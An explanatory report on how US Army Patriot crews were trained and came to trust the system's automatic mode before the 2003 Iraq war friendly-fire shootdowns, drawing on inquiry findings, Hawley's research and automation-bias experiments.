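# Patriot crew training and the mix of missiles and aircraft over Iraq in 2003

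## The Patriot battery, its crew and its firing modes

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, its crews prepared mostly for missile attack, but during the invasion they operated among many friendly aircraft. They shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) gives the death toll as three airmen. Understanding these errors requires knowing who sits at which screen and how much the computer decides before a person has to act.

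### Battery, battalion and higher command

The battery, which the Army also calls a fire unit, is the basic part of the system that can find and shoot at a target. It has one radar, a control van, a power plant, a truck with radio masts and up to eight launchers. The radar antenna stands at a fixed tilt and steers its beam electronically instead of turning, so a battery covers only one sector of the sky. The same radar searches for targets, follows them, queries them by radio and guides the missiles.

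Patriot batteries fired two kinds of missile in 2003. The PAC-2 bursts into fragments near its target. A radar on the ground illuminates the target, and a computer in the control van calculates the missile's steering. The smaller PAC-3, first used in combat that year, carries its own radar seeker for the last part of the flight and destroys the target by hitting it. A launcher holds four PAC-2s or sixteen PAC-3s.

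A battery needs about 90 soldiers, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. During an air battle, though, only the control van is staffed, usually by a crew of three. The Army calls this van the engagement control station. The tactical control officer approves targets and checks that the rules of engagement allow the shot. The tactical control assistant, an enlisted soldier, launches the missile. A communications operator keeps in touch with headquarters and the other batteries. *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a U.S. Army manual for the battalions, divides the work at the two main consoles between one operator who starts and watches engagements and another who makes sure that the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft.

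Up to six batteries report to a battalion, where a tactical director and an assistant sit in a similar van. The van has no radar, so they rely on data from the batteries. The battalion's computer determines whether two batteries are following the same object. If the batteries disagree about whose object it is and the software cannot resolve the conflict, the battalion crew decides. The crew can also order a battery to engage.

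An Army air defence brigade sits above the battalion. An Army handbook chapter from 2000, *Patriot Air Defense System*, describes three dedicated circuits that the two levels use to run the air battle: a data link for the computers, a voice line for the tactical directors to resolve identities, and another for their assistants to handle engagements. Permission to fire comes from outside the Army. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force, which manages the airspace. When the 2003 war began, however, a battery could fire in self-defence without Air Force permission.

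### From first detection to launch

The U.S. Army's 1987 manual describes an engagement in nine steps. It predates the software for use against ballistic missiles, so its typical target is an aircraft.

When a jet flies into a battery's sector, the radar detects it. Once the battery's computer has a stable track (the moving symbol that represents an object on the crew's display), it reports the track to the battalion. The battalion's computer compares it with other batteries' tracks and sends back anything already known about it.

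The battery must now determine what the object is, which the Army calls classification, and whose it is, which the Army calls identification. The software identifies aircraft by scoring each track on its position, speed, radio replies and any jamming. It adds points for friendly signs, such as flying inside an agreed safe-passage corridor, and subtracts them for hostile ones, such as flying inside a prohibited zone. It recalculates the score every few seconds and labels the track as some grade of friend, as unknown or as hostile. Units can choose among three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. The values are in a secret companion volume. An operator can override the label manually.

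A radio reply is the only evidence that can establish by itself that an aircraft is friendly. In identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery transmits a coded query that equipment aboard a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A valid answer in Mode 4, the encrypted form in use in 2003, immediately makes the track a "true friend" and overrides any label an operator has given it. Answers in Mode 1 and Mode 3/A, which are unencrypted, count for less. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence than a reply, because the aircraft may be an enemy, a friend's equipment may have failed or hold the wrong code, or the battery's own equipment may be faulty.

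Next the software checks whether the weapons control status allows it to engage the track. Under "weapons free" it may fire automatically on both unknown and hostile tracks, and under "weapons tight" only on hostile ones. Under "weapons hold" it may not fire automatically, although the crew can still engage a hostile track by hand. The manual recommends "weapons hold" where commanders most want to protect friendly aircraft.

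An eligible track then gets a threat assessment. Each battery has a list of places to defend, ranked by importance, and for each threatened place the computer works out how long the crew can wait:

time left to launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the Patriot missile

If the result is negative, the target may get through before a missile can reach it. The software queues the threats with the most urgent near the top and recalculates the queue every second.

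Just before launch, the system sends a last IFF query. A valid Mode 4 answer cancels the engagement, and a valid Mode 1 or Mode 3/A answer puts it on hold. If the battery's IFF equipment isn't working, the system skips this check and continues the engagement. Hawley's diagram of the decision cycle shows that the crew can still abort while the missile is in flight. In the 1987 manual, one way to do this is to switch off the radar's transmissions, which destroys any missile in the air but also makes the battery lose all its tracks.

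### Aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles

By 2003 the software also had to separate aircraft from missiles, and it did so largely by how a track moved.

An aircraft stays up on its wings and engines. It can turn, climb, slow down or hold a height for an hour. A tactical ballistic missile can do very little of this. Its rocket burns only in the first part of the flight, as the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) describes, and after that it coasts along an arc, as a thrown stone does. It comes down steeply and very fast. (Cruise missiles, despite the name, belong with the aircraft here: they have wings and an air-breathing engine and can fly level at low altitude.)

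An anti-radiation missile, usually launched from an aircraft, homes on radar emissions. A missile aimed at the Patriot radar has to fly towards it, so the obvious sign of such a missile is a fast track descending on the battery. But an aircraft can move like that too, at least for a while, if its route home brings it down over the battery.

Once a track is labelled a missile, the crew interprets everything else about it differently. A ballistic missile falling on a defended place is hostile by its course alone, as is an anti-radiation missile diving at the battery, so the label in effect also identifies the track as hostile. Missiles carry no IFF equipment, so the crew would expect no reply from one, whereas a missing reply from an aircraft ought to make them uneasy. The label also affects who may decide to fire. An anti-radiation missile threatens the crew's own lives, and under the rules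 at the start of the war they did not have to ask the Air Force before shooting at one.

### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

The system works in much the same way up to the queue in both firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it recommends targets and does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires when the time comes unless an operator stops it.

Specialists call the operator's role in automatic mode supervisory control, meaning that a person watches a process that a computer runs and steps in when necessary. Under the 1987 manual, the battalion sets an "operator override time" of 0 to 30 seconds for aircraft. A target must stay on the queue for at least that long before the system engages it, so that the operator can intervene. Whether 30 seconds is enough depends on what the operator can find out in that time. Hawley's main complaint about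 the design is that automatic mode is close to all or nothing. The crew can let an engagement run or halt it, but has few opportunities to influence how the computer reaches its decisions.

An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American system against long-range ballistic missiles. The Army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable because the stakes justified a very high tolerance of risk, and an object arriving at that altitude was unlikely to be an airliner or a friendly aircraft returning from a mission.

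Patriot works lower down, where the air is crowded and tracks are often ambiguous. Hawley took part in studies of the system from the late 1970s until the Army first fielded it in January 1984. Early results suggested that automatic mode did not suit conventional air threats. The engagement logic was "brittle", meaning it coped badly with unusual or unclear cases. Hawley recalls that the first guidance to units was therefore not to use automatic mode. The Army kept the feature because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

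The U.S. Army's own manual of February 1987 seems to conflict with this. It calls automatic the "preferred engagement mode" for Patriot because future wars were expected to be intense. The manual is a document of the time, whereas Hawley was writing some thirty years later, but the two accounts describe different years, and Hawley mentions a school of thought in the Army that favoured automatic operation from the beginning. Most likely, the early caution was real and did not last, or it never had everyone's agreement.

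Ballistic missiles changed the argument about automation. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ones, and even a sceptic has to accept a good deal of automation against them. The U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Reference Handbook* (2000) lists among their advantages a small radar signature, high speed at the end of the flight and little warning for the defenders.

Without air resistance, a missile that lands a distance *R* away would need a launch speed of at least √(*gR*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, and at that speed its flight would last √(2*R*/*g*). For a range of 300 kilometres, the launch speed is about 1.7 kilometres per second and the flight lasts roughly four minutes. The missile covers the last 50 kilometres in about thirty seconds, while a jet at 250 metres per second would take more than three minutes.

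The Patriot missile's own flight also has to fit into those thirty seconds. An override time at the top of the 1987 range would use up all of them, and there is often no time to telephone the Air Force. When several missiles arrive together, people who approve each step for each target can fall behind. Despite his criticism in *Patriot Wars*, Hawley regards a high level of automation as clearly necessary against a mass missile attack. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army was much more willing to rely on it afterward.

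A launcher must also be at "ready" rather than "standby" before the computer can fire it. After the first shootdown in 2003, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but had them drop their launchers to standby, so that someone could take a second look before any missile was launched.

Keeping the launchers on standby guards against an unintended shot only while everyone remembers which mode the battery is in. In semi-automatic mode, a launcher brought to ready still will not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, if an eligible target is already in the queue, only standby prevents a launch, so an order to bring the launchers to ready is in practice an order to fire.

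## What crews practised before the 2003 war

The Army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft. Its mission changed with the 1991 Gulf War, after which units used it mainly against ballistic missiles, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for matching equipment to the soldiers who use it.) By 2003 missile defence was the normal job. The main task of the battery that shot down the Tornado was to protect ground troops from missile attack, and the crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the aircraft appeared, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the British inquiry.

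The new mission called for different habits. A crew does well to fire at a ballistic missile as soon as it has confirmed the track, but with an aircraft, much of the work is finding out whose it is. A crew that trained mostly against missiles would get little practice at identifying aircraft.

A change of this size ought to start with a new job analysis, in which training designers list what an operator has to do and break it into tasks. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, give Patriot's move to defending against ballistic missiles as an example of when the Army needs a new analysis. They warn that designers are tempted to touch up the old list instead, because a proper analysis is slow and expensive. They also cite a 2003 finding by the Defense Science Board,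 which advises the Pentagon, that the Army rarely did these analyses properly for any system.

### The gunnery tables

New arrivals in a Patriot battalion worked through twelve sets of tasks called gunnery tables. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams for Air* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reprints one battalion's programme. It was published after the war, but the programme's sample forms carry dates from 1994, so the basic structure probably existed before then. *Missile Defense Certification* (Biggs, 2008), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes similar rules in the Army-wide manual of that time, with practice scenarios graded from 1 to 17 by difficulty.

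| Tables | Who qualifies | Deadline after arrival in the unit | Scenario level required |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–IV | Individual, basic skills | 90 days | 5 |
| V–VIII | Crew, intermediate skills | 180 days | 11 |
| IX–XII | Crew, advanced skills | 270 days | 16 |

Table VIII was the entry standard for a crew. People Hawley and Mares interviewed called it a "learners permit", meaning that a crew at that level could cope when things were what they appeared to be but might struggle otherwise.

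The battalion's list has 82 entries, of which 12 involve fighting an air battle. Most of the others concern maintaining, moving, setting up or reloading equipment. Some entries take far longer than others, so the count is a poor measure of training hours, but it shows how many other tasks a crew had to pass.

Soldiers could also move through the advanced tables quickly. On the sample form, a Sergeant Jones arrives in April 1994, passes Table VIII 159 days after arriving, and passes Table XII 44 days later. Jones may be invented, but whoever filled in the form presumably thought this pace was normal.

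### What the practice scenarios contained

The air battle tasks cover both enemy aircraft and ballistic missiles from the basic tables to the last, so on paper crews never stopped training against aircraft. But no task on the list deals with a friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed, or with a false track. The closest is processing the airspace order, which sets out how commanders have arranged the airspace. A crew could do this preparatory task perfectly without ever having to decide about an aircraft that didn't fit the plan.

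The final tests for intermediate and advanced crews used the same seven tasks, worded identically. Advanced crews faced a more intense battle and, under the rules that Biggs describes, fought it at night. The task list did not require the tracks to be more ambiguous for advanced crews.

According to Biggs, an intermediate scenario lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included hostile aircraft, missile raids and equipment casualties. Neither that account nor the battalion programme gives the number of friendly aircraft, false tracks or IFF failures in a scenario, and the Army Research Laboratory's reports give no proportions. Friendly tracks may well have been on the display, since a task list covers only what an examiner grades. It is therefore unknown how often crews had to tell friend from enemy in training.

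After the war, the Defense Science Board recommended that crews be able to train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises" (quoted in Hawley and colleagues). This is indirect evidence that crews were not already getting plenty of such training.

Biggs reproduces fourteen of the Army's measures for judging an engagement, including how many enemy aircraft a weapon destroys, what share get through and how many friendly casualties enemy aircraft cause. None counts friendly aircraft that the battery itself shoots down. One yes-or-no item records whether the crew followed the rules of engagement, but it would identify a friendly-fire shot only if the shot broke those rules. The Ministry of Defence found that the crew in the Tornado case had complied with them. Biggs was writing five years after the war, so crews in 2003 may have worked to a different list.

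Some Patriot soldiers trained alongside real friendly aircraft before 2003. DVIDS (1997), the US military's picture and news service, describes an exercise called Roving Sands, which brought together more than 20,000 people from American, Canadian, German and Dutch forces. The exercise's air defence network included a Patriot unit from Fort Bliss and worked with fighters and bombers. The description does not show how often a crew had to identify a friendly aircraft for itself.

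Repetition could also make a good scenario less useful. Hawley and colleagues say that after about three uses with the same group, trainees recognise the script and start to "game" it. A crew that remembers which track will turn hostile at minute twenty no longer practises identifying it.

### Eight or nine months to qualify

Experts told Hawley and colleagues that a new officer needed about eight months to qualify for one of the two main seats in the engagement control station. The officer spent roughly four months on Patriot during the basic officers' course, then as little as four in a unit.

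Training an enlisted Patriot operator took about nine months. The Army's course lasted 19 weeks, but more than half of it covered maintenance, which left fewer than ten weeks for learning to fight an air battle. After the course, an operator could qualify with as little as four months in a unit.

These estimates come from conversations in the years after the war, and the experts' answers varied. They describe the shortest normal route into the job, and the people on duty in March 2003 may have had much more experience.

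School was supposed to bring a soldier up to Table IV. Unit trainers told Hawley and Mares that new soldiers generally arrived below that standard, and that new officers did too. Hawley and Mares don't say whether the trainers were right, but they think it sensible for a unit to repeat the basics, especially if more than a month has passed since school, because air battle skills fade quickly.

The Army also tended to fix the length of a course first and fit the material into it. Trainees all started and finished together, although people learn at different speeds. Hawley and colleagues argue that trainees should leave a course when they reach a set level of skill, however long that takes.

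One yardstick comes from the psychologist Donald Norman, who holds that anyone needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert at a complex activity. At that rate, nine months would give fewer than 1,900 hours, even if every hour spent on maintenance counted as practice. Norman's figure is a rule of thumb for complex work in general and isn't based on air defence crews, but nine months would fall short of even half of it.

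### Israeli crews and air traffic controllers

The same report compares American Patriot training with two longer apprenticeships. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months to qualify:

- four months of initial training as an enlisted operator;
- at least four months in a unit, observing in the control van under supervision;
- two months of advanced operator training;
- seven months of officer training, four of them on air defence;
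- a year back in a unit, with a great deal of simulator work but no place on a crew that answered real alerts;
- two months on air defence tactics.

Only the best sergeants went on to officer training. The operator and control officer courses covered only fighting the air battle, not maintenance. Qualified operators took periodic practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

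En route air traffic controllers in the United States, who handle aircraft between airports, trained for 28 to 40 months. After passing aptitude tests, they spent four months at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy, where each student had about two instructors, one to mentor them and the other to check individual skills. They then spent two to three years as apprentices at a control centre. Controllers who moved to another centre had to repeat the apprenticeship, though experienced ones might finish it faster.

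Both routes took more than three times as long as the American Patriot route. Two organisations whose staff did similar work, watching a radar display and making quick decisions about aircraft, had concluded that it took years to learn. The US Army's timetable was a choice, since another army took much longer to train crews for the same weapon.

The comparison cannot show how much difference longer training would have made in 2003. Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for any of the three groups, and they say they are not proposing either the Israeli or the American civilian figure as the right length. The totals also measure somewhat different things. The Israeli 31 months include a general officers' course and a spell as an enlisted operator, whereas the American eight months count only Patriot training and time in the unit. Civilian controllers guide pilots who mostly cooperate, and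 they never have to decide whether to shoot one down.

How the Israelis and the controllers used their training time may matter more than the total hours. Both supervised learners at the console for long periods before trusting them to work alone. In the American units that Hawley's team saw, much of the practice was closer to free play, with crews running through a scenario without an expert beside them to explain why a decision had been good or bad.

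### "Rote drills"

A US Army board of inquiry examined the shootdowns. Its report is classified, but researchers at the Army Research Laboratory quote from it. The board criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" instead of "high-level judgment", and called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and Mares explain that this standard was Table VIII.

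The complaint was that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle in much the same way it taught them to set up a battery. Drill is a good way to learn to pack up, move and set up a battery, because the steps follow a fixed sequence, a simple rule covers each exception, and an examiner can grade the crew with a stopwatch and a count of mistakes.

In an air battle, the operator has to use the display and the radio to decide what to do next. Two good crews may reach the same correct decision in different ways, and the faster crew is not always the better one. Hawley and colleagues therefore wanted examiners to judge performance over a whole scenario, or a substantial part of one, as well as task by task.

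Suppose a track descends fast towards the battery, the computer labels it an anti-radiation missile and it gives no IFF reply. An examiner with a checklist would pass an operator who read the symbol correctly, sent the query, reported the track, confirmed that the rules allowed self-defence and fired within the time limit.

Yet the operator may never have considered whether the track was heading for a friendly airfield, or asked a neighbouring battery what it could see. The sequence has no step for these questions, although the answers might reverse the decision. A trainee could therefore meet every task standard and still be what Hawley and colleagues call "clueless" about the battle as a whole.

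The case for drills is that a crew that has to think about which switch to press has no attention left for the track, and against a ballistic missile it may only have time for a practised reaction. Hawley and colleagues, who criticised the Army's training, accept part of this argument and put routine skill first in their own training plan. They object that the Army stopped there and treated certified crews as fully qualified.

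After the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy spent more than ten years studying how crews make decisions. It concluded that operators of the ship's air defence system needed practice in adapting to ambiguous situations, and that crews had to train as teams. Hawley later reviewed about twenty years of the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot and found no mention of the *Vincennes*.

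Most of the public detail on pre-war training comes from Hawley and a few co-workers, who were also campaigning to change it. They are also the source for the Army board's words, so their reports and the board's criticism are not fully independent evidence. The U.S. Army's *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course*, a page about a course the Army created later, partly supports their account, stating that reports from the war and feedback from commanders pointed to a need for more emphasis on air battle management.

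### Inexperienced people in key positions

Short training matters less when a new operator sits beside an experienced one, but according to Hawley, the air defence branch tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in both the battery's and the battalion's control vans. A battery would turn to the battalion crew when it was unsure of a track, so inexperience there also removed a safeguard.

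The sample crew form from 1994 fits this description. It lists a second lieutenant, the Army's most junior officer rank, in the position that approves targets, and shows the lieutenant reaching the highest certification just over seven months after joining the unit. An Israeli control van on alert had three officers, all first lieutenants or captains. The Israelis chose their battalion tactical directors from experienced van crews and gave them six more weeks of training.

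The way the Army counted readiness may be part of the reason. Under the rules in Biggs, a battery needed at least two certified control-van crews and lost its own certification if it had fewer. This gave commanders a strong reason to certify newcomers quickly. Hawley and Mares accept that the 180-day and 270-day deadlines might be practically necessary for reporting a unit's status, but they do not think anyone can become competent in that time.

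Certification also hid differences in experience between crews. Biggs points out that two units with the same certificate count as equally ready, even if one has a specialist with four years' experience and the other has one with less than a year. The thesis recommends that the Army keep detailed records of certification events so that commanders could see these differences.

Army career paths also limited how much experience Patriot crews built up. Hawley and colleagues contrast Patriot with Army aviation, where warrant officers, a grade of technical specialist, remain pilots throughout their careers while other officers move on to staff work and command. They wanted a similar path for Patriot operators, which suggests that the Army didn't have one.

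It is hard to judge how much this mattered in March 2003, because Hawley describes a tendency but gives no figures for the experience of Patriot crews in general or of the people on duty during the shootdowns.

### Generic threats and false alarms

According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was "fully trained", but its training had focused on recognising generic threats, with less attention to the particular threats from Iraq and to spotting false alarms. The British inquiry found that this training contributed to the accident, along with a firing doctrine that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

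The crew was "fully trained" in that it had met the Army's requirement, but the Army board thought that requirement too low, a "limited standard". More effort from the crew under the same programme would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

Generic training makes some sense in peacetime, because the Army can't know where it will send a battery next. Biggs lists Patriot battalions in Germany, South Korea and Okinawa as well as in the United States. But once a unit was preparing for Iraq, it knew the enemy, and its crews could have studied which missiles Iraq had and how those would look on the display. This would have helped them to doubt an alarm that did not match what they had learned.

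The crews' generic training mattered more because Patriot's software was generic too. The Ministry of Defence found that the software's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. Crews trained in similarly general terms had little basis for correcting the computer.

A series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley reports that this information did not reach operator training or written procedures. When operators had trouble in tests, evaluators often dismissed it as an isolated training problem for schools or units to fix later, and in most cases nobody fixed it.

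## How crews came to trust automatic operation

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised units to keep the system out of automatic mode. By 2003 automatic operation against missiles was routine, and crews generally trusted the computer's information about a track. Most of this change came after the 1991 Gulf War, even though tests kept showing that the computer could misclassify objects.

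### The Scuds of 1991

Patriot crews first fought ballistic missiles in the Gulf War. Hawley writes that an engagement had too many steps for an operator to direct each one in the time available, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army at first reported a success rate of 80 per cent in Saudi Arabia, according to PBS. An Army history, *The Patriot Air Defense System*, quotes General Schwarzkopf, who led the American forces, predicting that historians would single out Patriot as "the key" to the campaign.

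Investigators soon disputed the success rate. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found strong evidence for only about 9 per cent of the claimed intercepts. In CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional inquiry, put the number of successful intercepts at two to four out of 44. According to the programme, most of the Patriot missiles that failed still exploded in the sky, so people believed they had hit their targets.

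Even a perfect record against Scuds would have revealed little about how the computer treated friendly aircraft. Crews in 1991 also had early warning that they would not always have later. Satellites often detected a Scud launch, and the alert typically came six or seven minutes before the battery engaged, according to a history of the war that PBS quotes. A crew takes a much smaller risk in trusting its own computer when it already knows from another sensor that a missile is coming.

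Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" with aircraft in automatic mode, which people attributed to errors in classifying and identifying tracks. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) describes friendly electronic-warfare aircraft that tested their equipment on the way north and set off a hostile response from nearby Patriot batteries. Neither account gives dates, units or a count, so it is hard to know how close Patriot came to shooting down an aircraft in these incidents. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, and the reports seem to have had little effect on what the Army did next.

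By Hawley's account, the Army adopted automatic mode as the way to use Patriot and reduced its crews' experience and training. Both decisions are consistent with the assumption that a more automated system needs operators with less skill, which Hawley calls one of the most common myths about automation.

By 2003 Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", words Hawley took from the classified reports of the boards of inquiry. The British inquiry described the crews' firing doctrine in almost the same terms, so the Army taught this attitude as well as it being a general mood. Crews also believed that the computer would not misidentify an aircraft as a ballistic or anti-radiation missile, so they had no reason to look for that error.

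### Test failures that crews did not hear about

Between the two wars, Patriot repeatedly targeted friendly aircraft in tests and exercises. According to CBS News, a 1996 Pentagon report found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s ("fratricide" is the military's word for friendly fire). The military later confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. Once, Patriot would have destroyed four F-16s flying in formation if its missiles had been real. According to Boese, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice during an evaluation in March 2000.

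None of these accounts gives the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot handled correctly, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They also do not distinguish mistakes about what an object was from mistakes about whose it was. But the operational tests Hawley describes did find classification errors, the kind of mistake that mattered in 2003.

CBS-11 News, a Dallas station whose reporter travelled with a Patriot battery during the war, found that a unit in Jordan had similar problems in the months before the invasion. Nobody warned the other crews or the pilots who would fly over them.

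The developers knew about the classification errors and looked for technical fixes, such as artificial intelligence and ways to recognise an aircraft without a radio reply, but their software upgrades solved only part of the problem. Hawley writes that the people responsible for Patriot assumed operators would compensate for the rest, but never tested whether they could. Meanwhile the Army was teaching those operators to trust the computer, so they relied on it not to make the errors they were supposed to catch.

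Army testing helped this contradiction survive. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that friendly fire received less money and attention than hitting the target. The PAC-3's test results help explain the pressure to get hits. In the four operational tests described in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, only two of seven missiles destroyed their targets.

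The Army's human-factors specialists, who studied how soldiers and equipment worked together, mostly examined controls, displays and symbols. They relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. Hawley, one of these specialists, points out that operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". For example, an operator who has never heard that the computer can mislabel a jet is unlikely to mention it on a questionnaire.

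The rules for following up test results also favoured hardware. If a test revealed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator tracked its progress. For poor training or procedures, the evaluator could inform the responsible commands, but they didn't have to acknowledge the finding. Hawley saw this at a software test a few years after the war, so it isn't direct evidence about the 1990s, but it fits what happened to the earlier findings, which didn't reach the crews' training or written procedures.

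### Hawley's warnings in the early 1990s

In 1992 Hawley was working on a project about automation for the air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas. After reading the research on people and automated systems, Hawley concluded that the Army was heading for trouble with automatic mode. Hawley urged caution on the people who developed Patriot's equipment and training, but they were not persuaded. Hawley then made the case in a paper called "The Human Side of Automation", which remained unpublished.

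Twelve years later, Hawley gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. One of the inquiry's technical specialists read it and said it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

It is hard to check what predictions were in the original version. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) contains a later version, which can't settle the question because it discusses the 2003 war and cites research from 2004. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994) is a better guide because it reports on work from October 1992 to September 1993.

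The 1994 report mainly warns that operators who watch a computer do the work may lose track of the situation and react too slowly when something goes wrong, and that over time they may also lose the skills they need to take over. Hawley foresaw the crews' difficulty in general terms, but the report does not discuss a computer mistaking aircraft for missiles, the error that set off the shootdowns.

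Hawley mentioned in passing research showing that people lose track of which mode a system is in when it has several. This remark came closer to what happened later. According to Hawley's later account, the tactical director either did not know or had forgotten before the second shootdown that the batteries were in automatic mode.

Hawley thought air defence was too fast for people to manage without automation, but he was not satisfied with semi-automatic mode. In that mode, the operator had to respond to the computer's decisions with a series of keyboard entries and switch actions. Hawley compared this to keeping a logbook, which people can do without thinking about what they are writing. Commanders might think a person was in control when that person was only pressing buttons.

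Hawley proposed letting crews choose settings between the two modes. They could, for example, identify some or all of the tracks themselves and let the computer handle the engagements. The team was building a simulator on a personal computer to test these settings, but the contract ended for lack of funds before any soldiers used it in an experiment. Hawley admitted that no one yet knew whether flexible automation would help.

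### The Patriot Vigilance study

The Army returned to these questions in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, sent an email that reached Hawley through the Army Research Laboratory. Vane wanted to know how to make crews vigilant at the right moment in a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also complained that operators took in too little of the information on their displays and trusted the automation absolutely.

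The laboratory's answer became known as the Patriot Vigilance study. In the summer and autumn of 2004, the team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss and watched Patriot units train and operate. It briefed Vane that October. The boards had already examined the two incidents in detail, so Vane asked for an explanation of how the air defence branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable.

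Hawley sets out the team's explanation as a chain of causes:

1. Designers automated the functions they could and left the operators with whatever remained. They paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. The team called this "undisciplined automation".
2. The computer misclassified tracks in tests. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and users either did not hear about it or did little in response.
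3. Faith in technology and the apparent success of 1991 made these errors seem unimportant. Units taught crews to trust the system.
4. Rote drills and inexperienced people in key positions left crews poorly prepared to question it.
5. Crews therefore relied on the computer more than its performance justified. They monitored it less closely and tended to accept its recommendations, which psychologists call automation bias. When it reported missiles that were not there, they fired.

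In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that the most surprising thing about the assessment was its lack of surprises. The team traced the crews' failings to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and was careful not to blame the crews too much.

The second link has the best support, because the military itself confirmed the friendly-fire problems in exercises. The fifth is more doubtful, because nobody had measured how much the crews trusted the computer before they fired. They may have fired simply because their doctrine told them to trust the system. Hawley says that they did what the Army had trained them to do. Showing crews how automation bias works would not change that doctrine.

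The team's method makes it difficult to choose between these explanations. The team started from two known disasters and worked backwards, which tends to make earlier events look like causes. The published account does not compare these crews with others who received a false alarm and held their fire, which might have shown what made the difference. The team observed training more than a year after the war. Hawley had also held much the same view since 1992, and might have been quicker to notice evidence that supported it.

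The study is still useful for what Vane wanted, a list of weaknesses the Army could fix. It can't show how much each weakness contributed to the shootdowns, or whether removing one would have prevented either of them.

### Why people miss a computer's mistakes

Psychologists have long studied Vane's question about boredom. According to research that Hawley and colleagues review, even highly motivated people have trouble keeping their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. A Patriot crew on alert might wait much longer than that for a missile.

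A person watching a computer has to know what correct behaviour looks like as well as pay attention. If designers could specify correct behaviour completely, they could program it and would hardly need the person. The operator is there for the unusual cases, which are the hardest to judge and come up least in routine work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1987 that automated systems might be relying on skills that operators had learned on older, manual equipment, and asked how the next generation would learn them.

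Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed. People check less after they have seen many correct answers, because checking starts to seem like a waste of time.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured this effect in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges for faults, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. When the computer's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33 per cent of the faults the computer missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes, they caught about 82 per cent. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did well in both conditions.

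A Patriot crew works in conditions like those of the volunteers who did badly, since it has radios and several displays to attend to and a computer that seems consistently reliable. The volunteers weren't trained operators, though, and no lives depended on whether they caught a fault. They also saw the computer fail many times in two hours, while a crew might go through a whole deployment without knowingly seeing it report a false missile. The rarity of visible failures probably makes the crew's task harder.

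*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment that covers both the volunteers' mistake of overlooking something and the Patriot crews' mistake of acting on something false. Eighty students carried out a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that told them when to respond to an event. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges in front of them were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed the instruction about 65 per cent of the time.

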